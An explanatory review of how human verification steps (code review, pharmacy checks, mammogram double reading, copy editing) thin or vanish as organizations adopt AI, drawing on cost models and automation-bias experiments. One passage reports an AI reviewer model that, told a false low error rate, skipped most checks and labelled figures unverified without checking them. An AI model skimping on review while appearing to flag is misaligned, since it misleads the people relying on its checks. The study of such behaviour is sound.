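# Which human verification steps disappear first when organizations adopt AI

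## Human checks and the ways they can disappear

A check, or verification step, is a point where a person or tool looks for errors in work before anyone uses it. Organizations that adopt AI often change their checks along with the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The share of code changes that a human colleague reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

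Pharmacies, screening clinics, software firms and newsrooms all rely on human checks, which take up skilled people's time. That makes checks an obvious place to save time once a machine can do part of the checking, or once it produces more work than the existing staff can review. The question is which checks go first, why, and whether more errors then get through. Some checks catch very little, and dropping one of them may simply remove a delay.

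### The usual chain of checks in four settings

The first check in a pharmacy is order verification, in which the pharmacist assesses whether the prescription suits the patient, given the dose, the allergies and the other drugs. After someone prepares the medicine, the pharmacist compares it with the prescription, a step called product verification. Technicians often do some of the checking too. In the five community pharmacies studied in *The Hidden Role of Community Pharmacy Technicians in Ensuring Patient Safety*, a technician picked and counted the tablets and matched the count to the label before the pharmacist's final check. The last chance to catch a mistake is at the handover. In many hospitals, a nurse scans barcodes at the bedside to confirm the patient, the drug and the dose. At a shop counter, a short conversation with the patient can still reveal a wrong drug or a known allergy.

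Breast screening programmes in much of Europe use double reading, in which two radiologists read the same mammogram separately and each decides whether the woman should come back for more tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration by a third reader or a meeting, so a cancer that both readers miss never reaches arbitration. Programmes differ in whether the second reader can see the first reader's decision. In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads alone.

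After writing a change, a programmer runs it and reads it through. Automated tests then compare the program's behavior with known right answers. The programmer opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that waits for review, and a colleague reads it, asks questions, and approves it or sends it back. The change merges into the code only after approval. Peer review catches bad changes and also spreads knowledge of the code around a team, so a team that gives it up loses both benefits.

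In news, the reporter checks names, figures and quotations against notes and documents. An editor asks whether the story holds together and whether the sources support its claims. A copy editor checks for mistakes in language, arithmetic and fact. Some magazines, most famously *The New Yorker*, add a fact-checker who goes back to the documents and calls the sources again. Most newspapers and websites have no fact-checker, and breaking news often goes out after only one editor has read it.

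*Using Risk Models to Improve Safety with Dispensing High-Alert Medications* (Cohen, Smetzer and colleagues, 2024) separates active controls, which a pharmacy sets up to catch errors, from passive ones, which happen to help. Its example of a passive control is a tablet that looks different from the usual one and makes the pharmacist stop. Because procedures don't list passive controls, an organization probably won't record their loss when people stop handling the work.

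### Five ways to lose a check

A human check can disappear in five ways:

- Abolished: the organization drops the step. A newspaper closes its copy desk, and stories go from the editor straight to the page.
- Replaced by a machine: software does the looking, and no person repeats it. A screening programme lets an AI system make the second read.
- Limited to some cases: people still check, but only a chosen part of the work. A hospital pharmacist verifies orders for high-risk drugs and lets the others through.
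- Thinned: the sign-off stays and the looking shrinks. A programmer approves a long pull request within a minute and writes nothing.
- No longer independent: the checker sees an earlier answer before forming one. A radiologist opens a mammogram on which software has already marked a suspicious spot, or has marked nothing.

Later sections classify findings by these five losses. Several can occur together, and the label depends on what happened to the human check. A pull request that only an AI reviewer has read counts as a replaced check. If no person or tool has read it, the check is gone.

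Abolishing, replacing or limiting a check tends to leave a signature missing from the records, whereas thinning a check leaves the signature in place. Thinning is much older than AI. In the children's hospital units studied in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, two registered nurses had to sign for each medicine, a process the researchers judged "performative at best." Staff and time were short, and some nurses saw no point in rechecking a familiar drug for a patient they knew. "It was right on Wednesday, it's still right today," one told the observer. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, a perspective essay without new data, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is present but lacks the practical capacity to judge independently. They also caution that when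 reviewers approve most of a machine's output unchanged, the machine may be very good or the review may be a formality, and it is impossible to tell which from the approval rate alone.

It is just as hard to tell from a log whether a check was independent. Straka, Gaunt and Grissinger (2017), in *Errors Originating in Hospital and Health-System Outpatient Pharmacies*, describe a patient who brought in a new prescription for 5 mg tablets of the opioid oxycodone. To save time, the pharmacist copied the patient's earlier prescription, which was for 30 mg, and forgot to change the strength. The same pharmacist filled the order and did the final verification. Every step took place, but the patient still received the wrong dose. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, draws on data from hospital wards where nurses carried out more than 90% of the double checks that policy required,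 but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's words or actions influenced the second nurse, and those checks did not significantly reduce errors. When the earlier answer comes from software, automation bias adds to the problem, because people tend to accept a machine's wrong answer or miss what it failed to flag.

New technology can also add a human check. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* (Shermock, Shermock and Schepel, 2023) compares American hospitals with Helsinki University Hospital. In the United States, pharmacists verify nearly every order before a nurse can give the drug, with exceptions for emergencies and for drugs given in a doctor's presence. In Helsinki, pharmacists verified only certain orders, in some units, on weekdays and after the fact. Helsinki had never had the fuller check.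 Its new records system, ordinary hospital software introduced between 2018 and 2021, enabled pharmacists to start verifying orders in advance.

### What a layer is worth

The usual reason for having more than one check is defense in depth, which means that an error must pass all of them to do harm. The best-known image of this idea comes from the psychologist James Reason (2000), who in *Human error* compares each layer of defense to a slice of Swiss cheese, except that the holes keep opening, closing and moving. One hole rarely matters, but harm comes when holes in many layers line up for a moment.

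Reason traced the holes to two sources. Active failures are slips and shortcuts by people in direct contact with the work, and they usually weaken the defenses only briefly. Latent conditions come from decisions by managers, designers and procedure writers, and they can lie dormant for years before combining with a slip and a local trigger to make an accident possible. Even a sound decision to let software take over a review step, or to double the volume of work without adding reviewers, would create a latent condition if it weakened the defenses.

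The Swiss cheese picture is open to interpretation. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger (2005) surveyed 85 people who said they knew the model well, most of them in health-care quality and policy work. On average, 15.3 of their 23 answers matched Perneger's own reading of the model, compared with 11.5 expected from guessing. When he asked how to make the system safer, 89% chose to plug a hole and only 32% chose to add a slice, although both answers fit the model. A small calculation is more useful than the picture for judging how much one slice helps.

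Suppose that 100,000 items pass through a process, that 1,000 of them contain an error, and that there are two checks which each catch 80% of errors when tested alone. The number of errors that escape is

1,000 × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂),

where c₁ is the catch rate of the first check and c₂ is the catch rate of the second check among the errors that the first one missed. The first check leaves 200 errors. What happens to those 200 depends on c₂.

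| Second check | Errors that reach it | Errors it catches | Errors that escape | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, catches 80% | 200 | 160 | 40 | 0.04% |
| Misses 60% of what the first check missed | 200 | 80 | 120 | 0.12% |
| None | n/a | n/a | 200 | 0.20% |

In the middle row, the second checker can still catch 80% of errors overall. Out of 1,000 errors, they might miss 120 of the 200 that the first checker missed and 80 of the 800 that the first checker caught, for a total of 200. An organization that tested each checker separately would score both at 80%, whether 40 errors got past both of them or 120 did.

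A check is ordinarily called independent if the checker does not see the earlier answer. The 40 in the table is correct only if the checks are independent in a stronger sense, where the second checker is no more likely to miss an error because the first one missed it. Two radiologists who never see each other's verdicts may still overlook the same faint tumor, because it is hard for anyone to see. Hiding the first answer removes only one cause of shared mistakes. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a short primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), gives the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. Labels on the X-rays, a mark on the skin and a look at the record in the operating room should each prevent it. In an emergency all of them can fail together, because everyone is in a hurry and the patient may be unconscious. Accident analysts call this a common failure mode,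 and AHRQ considers it distressingly common in health care.

Other losses can also let 120 errors through. If the second checker stays independent but looks at a random half of the items, 100 of the remaining 200 errors are never checked and another 20 are missed. If the second checker still signs off every item but catches only 40% of the errors, 120 also escape. Far fewer escape if the cases are chosen well. If the half that people still check contains 90% of the remaining errors, 56 escape, compared with 40 under a full check, which takes twice the labor. This is the best argument for limiting a check, and it depends entirely on whether the organization can tell in advance where the errors are.

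Replacing a person with a more accurate machine also does not guarantee that fewer errors will escape. If two people each catch 80% of errors and their misses are unrelated, 40 out of 1,000 errors escape both. A machine that catches 90% misses 100. If its misses are unrelated to those of the remaining person, 20 errors escape, half as many as with two people. But if the person also misses all 100, then 100 escape, more than twice as many as with two people.

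In the same example, an independent second check finds one error for roughly every 625 items it covers, and a dependent one finds one for every 1,250. Whether either rate justifies the checker's salary depends on how much harm a missed error does, and a missed tumor does far more than a misspelled street name. *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026), a randomized simulation with nurses, found that independent double checks took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. They improved error detection among experienced nurses but not among those early in their careers.

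Real chains of checks are longer, and their steps are less uniform. Cohen and colleagues had pharmacists and technicians from nine American pharmacies build fault trees, diagrams that follow an initial mistake past every later chance to catch it. The group also estimated how often each step fails, often starting from one slip in 1,000 for a person working under a single adverse condition, such as time pressure, and then adjusting. For warfarin, a blood thinner, the model predicted that a data-entry mistake would lead to a wrong dose or strength in 1.83 of every 1,000 prescriptions. For a wrong drug at the filling stage, it predicted about 9 in a billion.

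Much of that gap probably exists because a data-entry mistake also ends up on the label, so a pharmacist who compares the drug with the label finds that they agree. Rechecking the data entry during product verification was among the changes that reduced the modeled risks most. These figures are practitioners' estimates, not counts. The per-billion figure is also a product of several small probabilities, so it would rise steeply if one bad shift weakened several checks at once.

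### Showing that AI removed a check

To show that AI adoption removed a check, researchers need a record of the check from before adoption, the date of adoption, and a comparison group that did not adopt AI.

Records from before AI adoption matter because many checks were never as complete as the rules suggest. *Risk-Informed Interventions in Community Pharmacy* (Cohen, Smetzer and colleagues, 2024) used observers who watched customers collect medicines 2,733 times in 45 American pharmacies in the spring of 2010. Pharmacists counseled customers 19% of the time. The rate was 2.2% in Boston, where state rules required only an offer of counseling, and 61% in Phoenix, where the pharmacy board actively monitored a duty to counsel patients on new prescriptions. Counseling did sometimes work as a check, as 5 of the 519 conversations revealed an error or a potential error, including an allergy to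 the prescribed drug. An auditor who found almost no counseling in Boston after an AI rollout might blame the software for a gap that had existed for years.

The date has to be when people began using the tool, which can be well before or after the announcement. If the check was already shrinking by then, AI did not start the decline, though it may have sped it up.

A comparison group shows what would have happened anyway. The fall from 89% to 68% at the software company has a baseline and adoption dates but no comparison group for review, and He and colleagues present it as descriptive. If similar companies without AI tools had lost 15 percentage points over the same months, only 6 of the 21 points could be attributed to AI. Good comparisons are hard to find within a single organization. A programmer who never uses AI still sends pull requests to colleagues who are swamped by everyone else's,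 so AI adoption affects the comparison group too.

Budget cuts can remove the same checks. *The New York Times* eliminated its separate copy desk in 2017, years before newsrooms had chatbots that could copy-edit. The nurses who signed without looking were short-staffed, and software had not influenced them. The two causes are hardest to separate when a firm buys an AI tool and dismisses reviewers in the same quarter, because the timing fits both. Separating them would require comparison with organizations that made the cuts without the tool, or adopted the tool and kept the staff.

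Showing that errors rose after a check disappeared is a separate step, and it requires an error count that does not come from that check. Checks produce much of the error record, so losing one may lower the number of logged errors while the escape rate rises. Other signs of error can be slow to appear. Straka and colleagues found 33 reports from Pennsylvania in which a patient had taken at least one dose of an outpatient medicine in the wrong strength or amount. In 27 of them, the patient had taken it for a full month or more, and the mistake was discovered at a refill.

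## Theories of why some checks go first

Several theories of why organizations give up checks start from the fact that a check takes time today, while the errors it would have caught may not surface for months. Others start from skill, pay, or how people behave when they know someone else is also checking. Most of the theorists wrote about shipping, nuclear plants or factory work, and none set out to rank checks, so the predictions about which checks go first are inferences from their arguments.

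### The time a check costs

The simplest theory is that people stop checking when it takes more time than it saves. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates this point for someone who reviews an AI tool's drafts. A draft contains an error with probability q. The reviewer needs κ minutes on average to find an error, and the chance of finding it rises quickly at first and then levels off. With κ = 5, the reviewer finds 63% of errors in five minutes and 86% in ten. A found error takes R minutes to repair, while a missed one adds c minutes of work later, often for someone else.

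After V minutes, the reviewer has found the error with probability s = 1 − e^(−V/κ), so the expected cost of a draft, in minutes, is

V + q × [s × R + (1 − s) × c].

Another minute of checking adds one minute to this total. It also lowers the expected cost of errors, by q(c − R)/κ minutes at the start and by less and less after that. If even the first minute of checking saves less than a minute, the reviewer does best not to check at all. That is the case when q is below

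q† = κ / (c − R).

In Lijo's example, κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so an escaped error takes ten hours to put right. The threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. Above the threshold, the best checking time is κ × ln(q/q†), which gives these results:

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Drafts that go out with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

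As long as the error rate stays above the threshold, a better tool speeds up the work without reducing the errors left in it, because the reviewer responds by checking less.

On this theory, the first checks to go are those on work that is usually right, where errors are slow to find or quick to fix later. If finding an error took 20 minutes instead of 5, checking would take more time than it saved once the error rate fell below 3.4%. Even with the 5-minute check, a department that bore only 60 of the 600 minutes lost to a missed error would put the threshold at 10%, and would drop checks that save time for the organization as a whole.

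The calculation goes wrong when the reviewer trusts the tool too much. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error but the reviewer believes only 1% do. The reviewer then checks each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and 8.5% of drafts go out with an error instead of 0.85%. This saves about 12 minutes per draft, including the time no longer spent on repairs, but the extra errors add about 46 minutes later, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Anyone who measures only the reviewer's time will see a gain. Too little trust wastes less time. A reviewer who believed the tool was ten times worse than it was would lose about 7 minutes per draft. These figures depend on the shape of the search curve, but Lijo proves that for any shape, greater trust never leads to more checking or fewer missed errors.

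Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers. One Claude model checked short briefs that another had drafted, each with nine figures on three companies. Some briefs contained a deliberately inserted error. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's financial statement at a time, and was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking all nine lines therefore counted as 27 minutes, which saved time on average if more than 4.5% of the drafts were wrong.

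When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it checked everything or nothing in 96% of reviews. At an error rate of 2%, it looked up nothing in three out of four reviews, and at 10% or more it always checked every line. Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30% but told it the rate was 3%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. Using the time values in the instructions, too much trust saved 21 minutes per draft and lost 135.

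The reviewer model missed the errors because it did not open the lines that exposed them. Whenever it opened one, it corrected the wrong figure. Lijo also warned the model to treat the stated rate as unverified, but this helped little. In 26 of 40 reviews, it labeled the figure unverified and then checked nothing.

The experiment covers one reviewer model on one kind of task, with seeded errors and stated costs. It provides no direct evidence about people, who rarely know either the error rate or the cost of a missed error. The behavior of AI reviewers still matters, because they already read most code changes at the software company that He and colleagues studied. In Lijo's test, a wrong belief about the error rate was enough to stop most of the checking at once.

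### A check that seems to find nothing

Adding a good AI tool can make the human check that follows it look useless. In the earlier example of 100,000 items with 1,000 errors, a human who checks first and catches 80% of the errors finds 800, or one for every 125 items. If an AI tool goes first and catches 95%, only 50 errors reach the human, who still catches 80% of them, or 40. That is one for every 2,500 items. Someone who checks 200 items a day would go from finding one or two errors a day to finding one every two and a half weeks.

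If the human still catches the same share of errors as before, dropping the human check raises the number of escaped errors from 10 to 50. That is still far fewer than the 200 that escaped when the human worked alone, so a manager who compares error counts from before and after the change will see a 75% improvement and may never learn that keeping the human would have made it 95%. If the errors that get past the software are hard for the human too, and the human catches only 40% of them, dropping the check raises the number of escaped errors from 30 to 50.

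In Lijo's terms, the AI tool has cut the error rate that the human faces from 1%, just above the example's threshold, to 0.05%, far below it. With κ still at 5 minutes, the human check is now worthwhile only if a missed error does at least 10,000 minutes (about 167 hours) more damage than a caught one. The check is therefore still worth doing to catch a fatal drug interaction, but not a typo in a headline.

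Sociologists noticed the same problem in safety work long before AI. Freudenburg (1992), in *Nothing Recedes Like Success*, calls it the atrophy of vigilance. When safety work prevents a disaster, nobody finds out, so the work seems superfluous. When money is short, organizations protect the functions they consider core and cut the rest. They may keep cutting until an accident shows that they cut too far.

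Freudenburg's main example is the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that ran aground in Alaska in 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Tankers had entered or left the port more than 8,000 times over the previous dozen years without a catastrophe. During that time, the Coast Guard cut its radar staff there from 60 to 36, and the pipeline company disbanded its emergency response team. This evidence comes from hindsight, because organizations that made similar cuts and had no accident are rarely investigated. Still, it suggests that a human check behind a good AI tool is most at risk where errors surface late or in another department.

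### Skill kept in reserve

A person who checks work after an automated checker is also a backup in case the checker fails. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models what happens to this backup as the checker improves. Human skill and the checker both supply evidence about whether an item contains an error, so the more evidence the checker supplies, the fewer additional errors an extra unit of skill prevents. Skill fades without practice, and practice is expensive because people do by hand what the checker could do faster. An organization that wants to minimize its total costs, including harm from errors, will therefore pay for less practice as the checker improves.

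Gan and Gan simulated three organizations that differ only in the quality of their automated checker:

| Automated checker | Share of routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

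The organization with the best checker stops routine practice altogether. When the checker fails, the organization's staff catch 21.5% of errors, not much more than the 12.6% that people without the special training would catch. Retraining begins at once but takes time to work.

In the model, the organization knowingly lets skill decline, even though it bears all the harm from errors. A better checker is still worth having. Over a long run that includes failures, the organization with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. During failures, however, the organization with the best checker misses more, 41.3% compared with 23.0%. An organization that bears only part of the harm keeps even less skill. With the middle checker, an organization that bears 30% of the harm catches 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for one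 that bears all of it.

The result depends on the assumption that software and skill can substitute for each other. Some tools instead make an expert's interpretation more valuable, and improving such a tool could justify more practice. The percentages come from chosen inputs, not from a real workplace. There is some evidence from colonoscopy that unaided performance declines, and Gan and Gan propose a way for organizations to measure the decline themselves.

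In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an older version of the problem as one of the "ironies of automation." As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarizes it, the more an automated system does, the more its operators lose their skills and their grasp of the situation, so they are least prepared when they most need to step in. In Bainbridge's account, skill fades as a side effect of automation, whereas Gan and Gan's organization knowingly lets it fade. Mitchell and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents, which carry out many steps and keep asking a person for approval. They argue, in a position paper rather than an experiment, that after enough requests the person stops paying close attention.

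Both accounts predict that a backup check will weaken before anyone abolishes it. The reviewer stays on the schedule but becomes less able to find errors. In Gan and Gan's model, routine practice also disappears before formal training, because the first units of training are cheaper. An organization could therefore have good training records even though its backup check is weak.

### Pressure, habit and shared responsibility

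A check can also disappear gradually without anyone deciding to drop it. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) describes an organization's work as moving within three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and unsafe performance. Managers move the work away from economic failure by making it cheaper, and workers move it away from overload by finding easier methods. Both changes tend to bring the work closer to the boundary of unsafe performance. Safety campaigns counter this movement only while they last.

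Rasmussen thought defense in depth made this drift harder to notice, because skipping one of several checks has "no immediate, visible effect." Whether one person's shortcut is safe depends on the shortcuts other people are taking. In the earlier example, where 40 of 1,000 errors get past two independent checkers, 80 get past if one checker catches 60% instead of 80%. If both catch only 60%, 160 get past, although each checker might reasonably think the other was still catching 80%.

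Rasmussen found this pattern in the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, Belgium. The people in charge of cargo, passengers and schedules had each tried to save time or money, and none could see the combined effect. A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduces the drift. This shows that the theory is coherent but cannot show how often real organizations drift.

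The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers and managers had seen damage to the seals of the booster rockets on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, until they no longer treated it as a warning. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. A programmer who approves one AI-written change without reading it, and sees nothing go wrong, has a similar reason to do it again. If this theory is right, people are likely to stop doing checks that they first skipped as an exception to meet a deadline, even though the rules still require them.

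Having several checkers can make each one less careful. In 2004 the political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. One of his reasons was that people shirk when they know others are doing the same job. Norman (2004) applies this to reviews in *With safety and security, more can be less*. More than 100 people had reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft before it crashed, apparently because of switches installed upside down. Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have had a better chance of noticing the mistake, though a single crash can't establish that.

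The effect of shirking on security depends on how much each guard slackens as others are added. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, sets out the numbers in Sagan's illustration. One guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is worthless. If one alert guard is enough to stop an attack, two guards are 84% effective together and three are slightly worse. Bunn then shows that if each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 5% of its current level, overall protection rises to nearly 100% and stays there for any force of realistic size. No public data showed which assumption was right.

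Later work has not settled the question. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. In an experiment with a routine error-checking task, Conte and Jacobs, in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, found that a backup could strengthen or weaken people's sense of accountability, depending on the backup's status. If shirking is strong, duplicated checks should become less thorough before other checks do. They would then catch few errors, which would make them easy to abolish.

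Sagan's list of reasons also includes overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they know there is a backup. A programmer who expects an AI reviewer to catch mistakes might stop rereading their own changes before submitting them, so the first check to disappear would be one that nobody records.

Norman adds that the most dedicated workers often remove safety measures that stop them from getting work done, for example by propping open locked doors or writing down long passwords. A check that holds up a queue is likely to be removed for the same reason, and AI tools that produce more drafts or code changes make the queue longer. Because the people who remove these checks are trying to do their jobs well, urging them to work harder may make the problem worse.

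Pay and targets can have the same effect. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker who divides attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Rewarding the measurable tasks more draws the worker's attention from the others. Factory workers on piece rates, for example, may produce more goods but of lower quality, so a fixed wage can be better than a bonus for volume. A target to double output, like the one He and colleagues describe, carries the same risk if nobody measures how carefully engineers read each other's code.

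This theory predicts that checks that leave no record will lose attention first, such as a second look at a source or a question to a patient at the counter. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to two defenses. When an employer can't measure how well workers do something, it can restrict what they do, which is one reason to require checks by rule. It can also give the checking to someone whose pay doesn't depend on output. But a rule may preserve only the part of a check that an inspector can see, as with the nurses who signed for medicines without looking.

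### When dropping a check is right

Every check that an organization keeps uses time that could go elsewhere. If checking an item takes two minutes, finding one error in 2,500 items takes about 83 hours. In a department where one item in 125 still has an error that checking catches, a checker would find 20 errors in the same 83 hours. If the errors are equally serious, moving the checker to that department reduces harm without adding hours, and keeping the old check out of caution would let more errors through overall.

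One review in Lijo's experiment was not worth doing. The cheaper Claude model made no natural errors in 140 briefs, and a stronger model that checked every line of 20 of its drafts found nothing to correct. Drafting with the cheaper model and checking with the stronger one cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having the stronger model write the briefs alone, and neither approach produced errors. The 140 clean briefs put the true error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence, under the 4.5% at which a full check became worthwhile, although Lijo notes that counting them as independent audits is generous.

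Shirking strengthens the case for removing a redundant checker, whose presence may make the others less careful. In Gan and Gan's model, too, the organization with the best checker has the lowest expected costs, even though its staff are poorly prepared for a failure. Whether it should pay for more skill depends on how much failure it can tolerate. Requiring staff to always be able to catch at least half of all errors unaided would raise its costs by about 15%.

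An organization has good reason to drop a check if it has measured how often errors reach that check, counted all the harm a missed error would cause, including harm to patients, customers or readers, and knows what the remaining checks would catch on their own. The organizational theories suggest that organizations often drop checks without measuring these things. The two explanations can be told apart by where checks disappear first. If managers weigh risks and benefits well, checks should disappear first from low-stakes work with few errors. If drift and poor measurement are the main causes, checks should disappear where nobody notices, including from dangerous work.

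### Predictions to test

The theories imply that four kinds of check should go early. Many real checks belong to more than one kind, and some have features that make early removal more likely alongside others that make it less likely. For instance, a second reading of a mammogram duplicates the first, but it leaves a record, and a screening programme's rules may require it.

| Check that should go early | Reason | Most likely loss | Finding that would count against the prediction |
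|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated checks, such as a second reader | Each checker relies on the other, and the second finds few errors | Replaced by a machine, or thinned | Organizations keep second checks while they cut single ones |
| Checks that hold up a queue, such as code review before merging | The delay is visible every day, and AI adds to the volume | Limited to some cases, or thinned | Review rates and reading time per item hold steady as volume grows |
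| Checks that leave no record, such as an author's own rereading | Managers can't measure or reward them, and don't see them stop | Abolished without a decision | Observers see the check as often after AI adoption as before |
| Checks that no rule protects, such as a copy edit | Managers can cut them without permission | Abolished, or replaced by a machine | Required and optional checks shrink at the same rate |

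## Experiments on people who check after a machine

Several of the theories predict that when a machine performs well, the human check on its work will weaken before anyone abolishes it. Experiments can test this because researchers can plant errors in the work, decide what the machine advises, and count the errors people miss. Most of the experiments so far come from medicine.

### Pharmacists comparing pills

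In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (2025), Lester, Rowell and colleagues tested how AI advice affects product verification. Thirty American pharmacists each did 200 mock tasks online, 100 with AI advice and 100 without. Each task showed a photograph of the pills in a vial next to a reference image of the right pill, and the pharmacist accepted or rejected the vial.

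Half the pharmacists saw "black-box" advice, a set of marks showing whether the pill's imprint, color, shape and score line matched. The other half also saw a chart of the probabilities behind the AI's prediction. The AI normally identifies more than 98% of pills correctly, but the researchers chose images it got wrong much more often so that pharmacists would see enough mistakes. Of the 100 vials in the assisted tasks, 24 held the wrong drug. The AI advised accepting 2 of those 24 and rejecting 16 of the 76 correct vials.

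The table gives the share of correct decisions. Without AI there was no advice to sort by, so the same two figures appear twice.

| Vial and AI advice | No AI | Black-box advice | Advice with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI advises rejecting | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI advises accepting | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI advises accepting | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
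| Right drug, AI advises rejecting | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Lester and colleagues conclude from the second row that showing uncertainty protects patients from bad advice. The evidence for this is weak because each group had only 15 pharmacists and 2 vials, and the difference was 25 correct decisions out of 30 versus 23 out of 30. The last row, with 240 decisions in each group, is stronger evidence that wrong advice sways pharmacists.

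Advice helped overall. Pharmacists working alone rejected 81% of the wrong drugs, compared with about 91% for those with black-box advice and 95% for those who also saw the AI's uncertainty. But the AI alone would have rejected 22 of the 24 wrong drugs, or 92%, so pharmacists who worked after the black-box tool caught no more than it would have caught by itself. They rejected most of the wrong drugs it missed, but accepted a slightly larger number that it had flagged. They contributed mainly by accepting correct vials that the tool would have rejected.

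The pharmacists still checked the vials themselves. They were never faster with black-box AI advice than without AI, and they took 9.3 seconds to decide when the AI rejected a correct vial. With the uncertainty chart, they took 7.6 seconds on those vials and were faster than without AI on all other kinds.

The chart also made them more cautious. They rejected 5.9% of the correct vials that the AI had approved, compared with 0.8% under black-box advice. An average American community pharmacy dispensed about 1,215 prescriptions a week in 2022. If nearly all were correct and the AI approved them, these rates would mean about 72 needless rechecks a week with the chart and 10 with black-box advice. Comparisons with unaided work are less certain than comparisons between the two displays, because the tasks without AI used different images.

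### Following wrong advice, and missing what the machine missed

Following a machine's wrong advice is an error of commission, and overlooking a problem it did not flag is an error of omission. Gan and Gan cite earlier research that found both forms of automation bias in experts as well as novices, even after training and instructions meant to prevent them.

The best-known experiment on radiologists is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 of them to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

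| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps overstate the harm done by wrong advice. Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so the gaps also include any help the correct suggestions gave. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that systems in clinical use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40.

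In a 2025 experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among the most experienced. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, but the pattern by experience matches the mammography result.

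Experience gives less protection against errors of omission. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied 10 readers from the British breast screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms unaided, then the same ones six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. Readers found a median of 71% of those cancers unaided and 39% with the AI.

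This directly measures how often a second check catches errors that the first one missed. Readers working unaided missed 29% of the cancers that the machine had failed to mark. When they could see that the machine had marked nothing there, they missed 61%. An organization that judged its readers by their unaided scores would expect them to catch nearly twice as many of the machine's misses as they did.

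Whether such a tool does more good than harm depends on how often it misses cancers. Suppose an AI flags 90 of every 100 cancers, and readers' catch rate on the other 10 falls by the same 32 points. Readers then miss about three more of those 10, so the AI's marks must help them find three or four more of the 90 to compensate. If the AI flagged only 70, its marks would have to help readers find about ten more of the 70.

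False alarms did not mislead these readers. They correctly cleared 39% of the normal mammograms that the AI had marked, up from 21% unaided. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such mammogram that six of the ten readers would have recalled unaided, but only two would have recalled with the AI's three marks showing. All three marks had suspicion scores of 35% or less, which may have reassured the readers. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' eyes moved almost as they did unaided, with 0.44 fixations a second compared with 0.47. The readers may have looked at the right places and judged them less suspicious.

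AI support can also direct attention well. Hall (2025) reports a study in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without a different tool. With the tool, they spent longer looking at the lesions and were about 4% better at telling cancers from normal cases, measured across all possible recall thresholds. Their reading time did not change.

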